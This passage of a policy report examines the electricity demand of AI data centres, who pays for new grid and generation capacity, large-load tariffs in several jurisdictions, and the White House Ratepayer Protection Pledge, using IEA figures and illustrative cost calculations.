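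| Known uses of AI | 13.5 EJ less | Case studies scaled up to whole sectors |

Adding the three together would give a range from a saving of about 5 EJ to an increase of about 12 EJ, so it is uncertain whether energy use would rise or fall. The total would also mix a projection, an exploratory calculation and a potential that companies may never reach.

The two figures also measure different kinds of energy. The savings are in energy delivered to users, and the world consumes about 450 EJ of that a year. The growth estimate seems to refer to total demand, including losses in power plants, since 19 EJ is 2.6% of about 730 EJ.

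The effects also influence one another. A factory that cuts its energy bill has become more productive, so some savings may already be counted in the growth estimate. Some may also be lost to the Jevons paradox, which the IEA calls a rebound effect. The IEA is right not to publish a single number. The 13.5 EJ of savings is what might happen, while data centres' consumption is what the IEA expects, so comparing the two does not show that AI saves as much energy as it uses.

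### Who is paying for the data centres

Whether AI brings faster growth also matters to the investors paying for the data centres. The IEA reports that capital spending by the largest tech companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. For 2026, company plans and analysts' estimates from early in the year add up to $715 billion.

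These companies used to pay for their investments out of earnings. In 2026, investment was set to use almost all of the cash from their operations, so they were borrowing more. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025.

The IEA expects $3.9 trillion to go into data centres between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. That looks low next to the companies' own plans. If they kept spending at the 2026 rate, they alone would spend almost $3.6 trillion over the same period, although not all of that would go into data centres. The IEA takes its breakdown of the $3.9 trillion from its 2025 report, which was published before memory prices rose about tenfold. More expensive servers raise spending without using more electricity, so the investment figure could be too low even if the projection of electricity demand is right.

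About a fifth of the $3.9 trillion, or $780 billion, is for energy: power plants, grids, backup generators and batteries that protect servers from outages. This ranges from $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion depending on the demand case. The IEA expects the whole energy sector to invest about $18 trillion over the same period, so data centres would account for around 4%.

### Do energy shares move with AI shares?

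Share prices show what investors expect. From December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to January 2026, the market value of American utilities in data-centre hotspots rose by 38%, compared with 17% for other American utilities. Both groups did worse than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which rose by more than 70%.

The IEA also tested whether energy shares now move more closely with AI shares from day to day. In simplified form, it estimated

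*r*energy = *a* + *b* × *r*AI + *c* × *r*AI × *post* + controls

where *r* is the day's percentage change in share prices, and *post* is 0 before the release of ChatGPT and 1 afterwards. The data begin in January 2018. The controls cover general market conditions and changes in the law, such as the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy in the United States. If *b* were 0.2 and *c* were 0.5, a 1% rise in AI shares would have come with a 0.2% rise in energy shares before ChatGPT and a 0.7% rise after it.

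For most kinds of energy company, including American utilities, *c* did not differ significantly from zero. The link strengthened most for American nuclear companies and for makers of gas turbines and grid equipment. That fits the long waits for turbines and transformers, since a company with a five-year backlog can charge more.

The test can miss effects that don't show up in daily movements. If a utility signs a contract with a data centre, its shares may rise once and then behave as they did before. Regulators also limit what many utilities can earn, so investors may see little extra profit even when a utility builds a lot for data centres. The result for utilities therefore can't show whether their customers pay more, but it suggests that investors don't expect data centres to transform the energy business as a whole.

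A stronger link with AI shares has risks. A high share price lets a company raise money for new factories cheaply. But if investors lost confidence in AI, turbine makers and nuclear companies could find it harder to borrow or refinance their debts, even if their other customers were still ordering.

There have already been signs of doubt among investors. Specialised data-centre companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius more than doubled in value between March and October 2025, but had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. The big tech companies' value stopped growing over the same months, while chip manufacturers' kept rising.

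### What happens if spending falls

An asset is stranded if it loses its customers before it has earned back its cost. Suppose a utility borrows $2 billion at 7% to build a 1 GW gas plant for a data centre and plans to repay it in equal instalments over 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still owes about $1.7 billion. Servers may need replacing after five years anyway, so a tech company can leave then without losing much equipment.

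The plant might still have value. If other demand is growing, the utility can sell the electricity to other customers, and the extra supply may lower wholesale prices. The loss is greatest where the plant was built only to serve a single data centre.

Large equipment makers have some protection because they sell to many kinds of customer. Siemens Energy, for example, has €42 billion of orders for grid equipment. Smaller firms are taking more risk. Boom Supersonic, a company developing supersonic aircraft, plans capacity for 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

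Nuclear start-ups are probably the most exposed. Tech companies have contracts for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants, mostly firm commitments lasting up to 25 years. They also have agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Most of these agreements are less formal and have no firm financing yet. The IEA warns that these projects would suffer a serious setback if the tech companies pulled back.

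If a data centre's contract requires it to pay for a minimum amount of power or pay a fee for leaving early, those payments cover some of the utility's $1.7 billion. Otherwise, the utility may ask its regulator to let it recover the money from its remaining customers.

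## Tariffs, connection rules and agreements between governments, utilities and tech companies

In *Key Questions*, the IEA discusses several measures, including contracts that make a data centre pay if it closes early. Most of the measures fall under three principles: governments and grid operators should plan for data centres before the demand arrives, data centres should be flexible about when they use the grid, and governments should remove the barriers that keep energy companies from using AI.

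### What the IEA asks of each party

The IEA gives tech companies, grid operators and governments different jobs:

- Tech companies should disclose more about how much electricity they will need and when. They should also use their batteries and generators to support the grid.
- Grid operators should reform their connection queues. They should also consider non-firm connections, whose supply they may cut back at agreed times, and offer faster connections to data centres that provide demand response.
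- Governments and regulators should speed up permits, decide who pays for new lines and power plants, and set rules on data, cybersecurity and skills that help energy companies adopt AI.

Better disclosure would help with the inflated queues in Texas and PJM, where planners can't easily tell whether one developer has applied in several places. The IEA doesn't say in its principles whether governments should make disclosure compulsory. Companies have a reason to withhold their plans, since a rival that knows where they plan to build could buy the land or reserve the grid capacity first.

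The agency also suggests "use it or lose it" rules, which would let an operator give unused reserved capacity to the next project in the queue. Data centres fill up over several years, so the operator would need an agreed schedule to judge whether unused capacity will be needed later.

The third principle has the least to do with electricity prices in the next few years. The IEA reports that open electricity data policies cover only 10% of global electricity consumption, which makes it harder to train software for the grid. It also hopes that visible benefits from AI will make people more willing to accept data centres.

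### The promised forum

When the report came out, Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said the agency would "soon launch a new platform for government and industry" to discuss energy and AI regularly, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

The platform doesn't seem to have started. In early December 2026, the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* page described the agency's past conference, its data observatory and its work with the G7, but didn't mention the platform.

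The agency has held similar meetings before. More than 500 people attended its conference on energy and AI in December 2024, and from April 2025 it ran a series of government and industry dialogues with Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year. The IEA's work plan for 2025–2026 had promised regular dialogues in which participants would point out new risks and comment on the agency's analysis.

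A permanent forum would be most useful if companies shared their construction schedules, because the IEA now has to estimate demand from server shipments and satellite images. The forum would have no power over bills, which depend on national and state regulators.

### Shallow and deep connection charges

Customers pay for the grid mainly through network charges, which are based partly on the kilowatt-hours they use and partly on the capacity they need. New customers usually also pay a one-off connection charge. This charge is called shallow if it covers only the equipment that links the site to the grid, and deep if it also covers reinforcements the connection requires elsewhere, such as a larger substation.

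Suppose a 500 MW data centre needs a $50 million grid link and $200 million of grid reinforcements. With a deep charge, it pays the full $250 million at the start. With a shallow charge, it pays $50 million, and the utility recovers the other $200 million from all its customers through network charges. At 7% interest over 40 years, those customers pay $15 million a year.

Other customers don't necessarily lose from a shallow charge, because the data centre also pays network charges. If it draws 400 MW on average, it uses 3.5 TWh a year, and about $4.30/MWh of its network charges would cover the reinforcements. Anything above that helps to pay for the rest of the grid. If half the halls stay empty, though, it would have to pay $8.60/MWh to cover the same cost. A deep charge avoids this risk because the utility gets the money in advance.

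Deep connection charges can be unfair to the data centre. Utilities build lines and substations in large steps, so a factory that connects two years later may use spare capacity that the data centre paid for.

The IEA compares the rules for connecting data centres to the grid in five places. Data centres in PJM and California pay for the direct connection and any applicable grid upgrades. In Germany, they pay for the direct connection and sometimes a contribution based on capacity. Ireland and Singapore charge only for the direct connection, but they limit which data centres can connect.

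### Minimum bills, collateral and exit fees

A large-load tariff is a set of charges and contract terms that applies only to very large electricity users. By the IEA's count, regulators or utilities in 24 American states have approved or proposed some combination of these terms:

- collateral, which the utility can keep if the developer never builds the data centre
- a ramp schedule, in which the developer states how quickly its demand will grow
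- a minimum bill, which the customer pays for up to 20 years even if it uses less electricity than planned
- an exit fee for closing early

The utility in the earlier stranded-asset example borrowed $2 billion for a 1 GW gas plant and repays $189 million a year for 20 years. Suppose the data centre signed a 15-year contract with a minimum bill of 80% of the annual repayment. If it used only 40% of the plant's capacity, it would pay $151 million a year, compared with $76 million if it paid only for the capacity it used. Other customers or the utility's shareholders would have to cover $38 million a year instead of $113 million.

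If the data centre closes after five years, the utility still owes about $1.7 billion. An exit fee equal to the remaining ten years of minimum payments would be worth about $1.06 billion after discounting at 7%. That leaves around $660 million uncovered unless someone else buys the electricity. Removing the risk completely would require a 20-year contract with a 100% minimum.

The utility must also be able to collect the exit fee. A developer may create a separate company for each site, and that company might own little besides a building and some ageing servers. Collateral or a guarantee from the parent company is therefore as important as the size of the fee.

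Collateral should also discourage speculative applications, but it may deter small developers more than large ones. A company that needs one 500 MW site might apply in five places. If each application required $50,000 per megawatt, the four spare ones would tie up $100 million. A speculator might not have that much money. A tech company with servers already on order could lose about $3 billion of equipment time if a site of that size opened a year late, based on the earlier estimate for a 1 GW site. It would therefore have good reason to post the $100 million to reduce the risk of delay, especially if it gets the money back.

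### Rules in Virginia, Quebec, Ireland, Singapore and Texas

Most countries still charge data centres under the same tariffs as other large customers. The places in this table have done something different.

| Place | Measure | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Separate rate class with minimum charges, exit fees and long contracts | The risk of unused equipment |
| Quebec | Proposed rate about twice what large customers pay now | The price per unit |
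| Ireland | Onsite generation as a condition of connecting | The need for new power plants |
| Singapore | Government allocation of data-centre capacity in rounds | The total amount of new demand |
| Texas | Senate Bill 6, on connections and demand response | The queue and demand during shortages |

Virginia's new rate class takes effect in January 2027 and covers customers whose peak load is over 25 MW and whose average load is over 75% of that peak. It should include most large data centres, because their load is usually steady enough, and could also include factories that run day and night.

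A new data centre might look less steady than it is because its load is still growing. If the load rises evenly from 20 MW to 100 MW over a year, it averages 60 MW, which gives a load factor of only 60%. Regulators can prevent this from becoming a loophole by using the contracted load instead of the first year's readings.

The IEA warns that new protections may also fail to cover costs that arose before they took effect. This matters in Northern Virginia, which already has a huge data centre cluster.

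Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's electricity utility, wants to charge its higher rate to data centres above 5 MW. This would bring in more money per unit of electricity sold, but an empty data centre would pay nothing extra unless the rate included a minimum bill. Doubling the price may also lead developers to build elsewhere. The IEA sees this conflict between sharing costs fairly and staying competitive as central to the policy debate.

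Ireland increasingly requires new large electricity users to provide their own generation. The rest of the system then needs fewer plants to meet peak demand, but the developer has to pay for spare turbines or another backup. If the new plants burn gas, the requirement also doesn't reduce Ireland's dependence on it.

Singapore has the most direct control over the growth of data-centre demand. It has limited new connections in the past and now allocates data-centre capacity in rounds, so demand can't grow faster than the government allows. This suits a small country with little room for new power plants. The rounds don't change how the country divides grid costs, since data centres pay the regular tariff for their customer class.

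The IEA's work plan cites Texas's Senate Bill 6 as an example of legislation to reform how data centres connect to the grid and to get more demand response from them. Texas especially needs the connection reform because its queue is full of data-centre projects. If the new process removes even half of the speculative projects, planners will have a much better idea of what to build.

### Federal and PJM rules in 2026

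State regulators set most American retail rates, while FERC regulates wholesale markets and long-distance transmission. In June 2026, FERC issued "show cause" orders that directed regional grid operators to revise how they connect data centres and other large loads, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising*. The operators' tariffs must include cost recovery agreements, so that projects pay for the infrastructure built for them. FERC left it to the states to stop costs from shifting among retail customers.

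Because of this division of powers, a state in PJM can write a strict tariff for its own data centres, but its households still pay more if data centres in a neighbouring state push up the price in the shared capacity auction. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that no state can fully protect itself from these market costs, so PJM and FERC will have to act.

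Governments, utilities and tech companies have made limited progress on tariffs, connection rules and agreements. In 2025, the US energy regulator FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to clarify who pays when a data centre sits next to a power plant. The question came up again in 2026 over PJM's backstop procurement, which PJM has delayed.

In July, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a ratepayer protection bill with votes from both parties. It would require state commissions to consider a strategy for making data centres pay their own way, but not to adopt one.

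### The White House pledge

On 4 March 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) names them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The text, in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains five commitments:

1. Build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay its full cost.
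2. Pay for all the grid upgrades that their data centres require.
3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment provided for them whether they use it or not.
4. Hire local people and help to train them.
5. Work with grid operators on reliability and, whenever possible, make backup generators available during shortages.

The first commitment goes further than most tariffs because it requires electricity from new or "otherwise additive" power plants. The second amounts to a deep connection charge, and the third to a minimum bill.

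Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) declares that the pledge carries out national policy, but the proclamation imposes no penalties. Inside Climate News pointed out that companies can withdraw at any time. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, reports that experts are deeply sceptical of a purely voluntary promise, citing Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School. The commitments become enforceable only when a company signs a contract containing them or a regulator puts them into a tariff.

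Many more organisations have joined the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* since March. Large utilities such as Duke Energy and NextEra, along with a handful of Republican governors, signed in July, bringing the total to nearly 200. According to the pledge's website, more than 300 organisations had joined by late November. The website also states that they deliver about 80% of the power used by American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people.

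The 263 million seems to be the number of people the signatories serve or govern, not the number whose bills the pledge has lowered. The signatories include national trade associations and small rural co-operatives that may never have a large data centre. The utilities' signatures still matter, because the tech companies can't negotiate separate rates on their own.

### Evidence of compliance

The White House site lists the signatories and their commitments, but not the power plants they have paid for or the rates they have negotiated, so it is hard to check whether any company has kept its promise. The administration has pointed to several deals between utilities and tech companies that should save customers money, but Latitude Media found that all of them were made before the pledge.

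One of those deals is between Google and DTE Energy, a utility in Michigan. DTE expects it to bring customers $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years, an average of $85 million a year. In 2026, DTE asked for a rate increase of $500 million. If that figure is annual, as is usual for such requests, it is about six times the average yearly benefit. DTE promised not to file another request until at least 2028, provided that Google and Oracle both get their data centres running.

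In Louisiana, the utility Entergy expects its agreements with Meta to save customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. Entergy also wants to buy an ageing gas plant in Texas. A consultant to Louisiana's regulator said the plant would mainly serve Meta's data centre and raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta say it is for general growth in demand. Both claims could be partly true, because a plant that feeds the whole grid serves more than one customer.

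American utilities had asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026 by the time the large utilities joined the pledge in July. If regulators approved all of it, the average price would rise by a little under half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Utilities are also paying for storm protection, regional transmission lines and more expensive gas, and much of that spending would be necessary without data centres, so the requests don't show that companies are breaking the pledge.

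CleanTechnica's *Utilities & Big Tech Pay Lip Service, “Pledge” to Keep Costs Down* (2026) reports that the environmental group Sierra Club sees "minimal tangible progress" so far. The group gave Duke Energy an F for keeping coal plants open and building gas plants at customers' expense. The grade mainly reflects Duke's choice of power plants, so it is weak evidence on whether data centres pay for the electricity they use.

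### Contracts for renewable and nuclear power

Tech companies had been making direct deals with energy companies long before the pledge. According to the IEA, they signed about 40% of the power purchase agreements that companies made for renewable electricity in 2025. A long contract gives the developer of a wind or solar farm a predictable income, which makes it easier to borrow to build. Some of those farms would have gone ahead with another buyer, so the contracts add less new supply than their total capacity.

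A contract with a nuclear reactor that already supplies the grid may not add generating capacity, but restarting a closed reactor does. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to buy power from the former Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which is to reopen under a new name. The IEA's total of 7.1 GW of nuclear contracts includes restarts and upgrades, but also deals that extend the life of running plants or buy their existing output, so it doesn't only measure new capacity.

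Tech companies' agreements with small modular reactor projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026, though most still lack firm financing. The 45 GW is almost as much as the data-centre capacity the IEA expects the United States to add by 2030. But data centres that open in the next few years will need electricity from other sources, even if their owners eventually buy from these reactors.

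The agreements may still help other customers in the long run. If tech companies pay the high cost of the first few reactors and manufacturers learn to build them more cheaply, utilities could buy later ones for less. The IEA thinks public money will also be needed, so taxpayers may share the risk.

### Do these measures protect households?

The data centre industry says it already covers its own costs. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, told Inside Climate News that its members were committed to paying their full energy costs, and Microsoft made a similar promise in a five-part plan. The best numerical support is an industry-funded calculation by E3, which found a small surplus for a data centre in Virginia. Georgia Power says growth from data centres and factories will let it lower household bills by $102 a year in 2029, a promise customers will be able to check.

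The IEA expects large-load tariffs to protect utilities from losses but considers it "less clear" how far they will protect consumers. Few US states have passed laws that require data centres to cover all their costs. Georgia's legislature considered a bill to ban utilities from passing the cost of electricity investments for data centres on to consumers, but abandoned it for more flexible protections. The agency adds that data centres could subsidise other customers or be subsidised by them.

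Much of the disagreement is about what "full cost" means. It is easy to charge a data centre for a line that serves only that site, but harder to divide shared costs. In another invented example, a utility has a peak load of 9 GW and shared grid costs of $900 million a year. Data centres add 1 GW to the peak and $200 million to the annual costs. If the regulator splits the new total of $1.1 billion according to each group's share of peak load, data centres pay a tenth, or $110 million. Everyone else pays $990 million, $90 million more than before.

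Consumer advocates could reasonably call the $90 million a subsidy. The data centres could reply that they pay the same amount per kilowatt as everyone else, and that nobody charges a new housing estate for the whole cost increase it causes. A minimum bill guarantees that data centres will pay their $110 million but doesn't increase that amount, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. A separate rate class can help because it lets the regulator assign more of the new costs to data centres directly.

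Higher market prices are another way for costs to reach households:

| Cost | Measure that can cover it | What may be left for others |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the grid | Any connection charge | Little |
| Reinforcements elsewhere | Deep charge or high enough network charges | Part of the cost if charges are too low |
| Plant or line built for unused demand | Collateral, minimum bill and exit fee | Debt beyond the end of the contract |
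| Higher wholesale or capacity price | New supply or lower demand at peak times | Most of the increase if supply comes late |

As in the earlier PJM example, a new data centre can raise the capacity price for every buyer, and so its neighbours' bills, even if it obeys every term of a large-load tariff. The price might not rise if the data centre brought enough reliable new capacity with it. For households in PJM, the promise of new supply is therefore probably the most valuable part of the White House pledge. It is also one of the hardest to keep on time, given the waits for turbines and grid connections.

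In *Ratepayer protection reality part 1*, the Regulatory Assistance Project expects tech companies to struggle to keep the pledge, for similar reasons. It recommends focusing on generation and transmission, because large data centres connect to high-voltage lines and rarely affect the cost of local distribution. It finds strong evidence that data centres already raise household costs in PJM states that have fully opened their electricity supply to competition.

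Tariffs may work better where a utility owns its power plants, because the regulator can put the cost of a new plant into the data centre's rate. The result still depends on how much the regulator knows. Silverman notes that it is hard to separate the cost of serving data centres from the cost of serving other customers, and the utility usually knows more about this than the people checking its figures.

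### Public opposition

Voters in at least one US state have become more hostile to data centres while regulators work on these rules. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* reports that 70% of Wisconsin voters in a February 2026 Marquette University poll said the costs of new data centres outweighed the benefits, up from 55% six months earlier.

The survey took place just before the companies signed the White House pledge, so it doesn't measure the pledge's effect on public opinion. Brookings calls the pledge an important step but doubts it will be enough to reduce the opposition.

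Opponents can also block or delay projects, as they did in 2025. Blocking a project can spare local customers the cost of a new line or substation. But if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM, the project still adds to the demand that sets those customers' capacity price.

Even a tariff that made data centres pay all of their electricity costs would not address public objections unrelated to bills. The IEA says that surveys increasingly find people worried about what AI will do to jobs, the environment and society in general.
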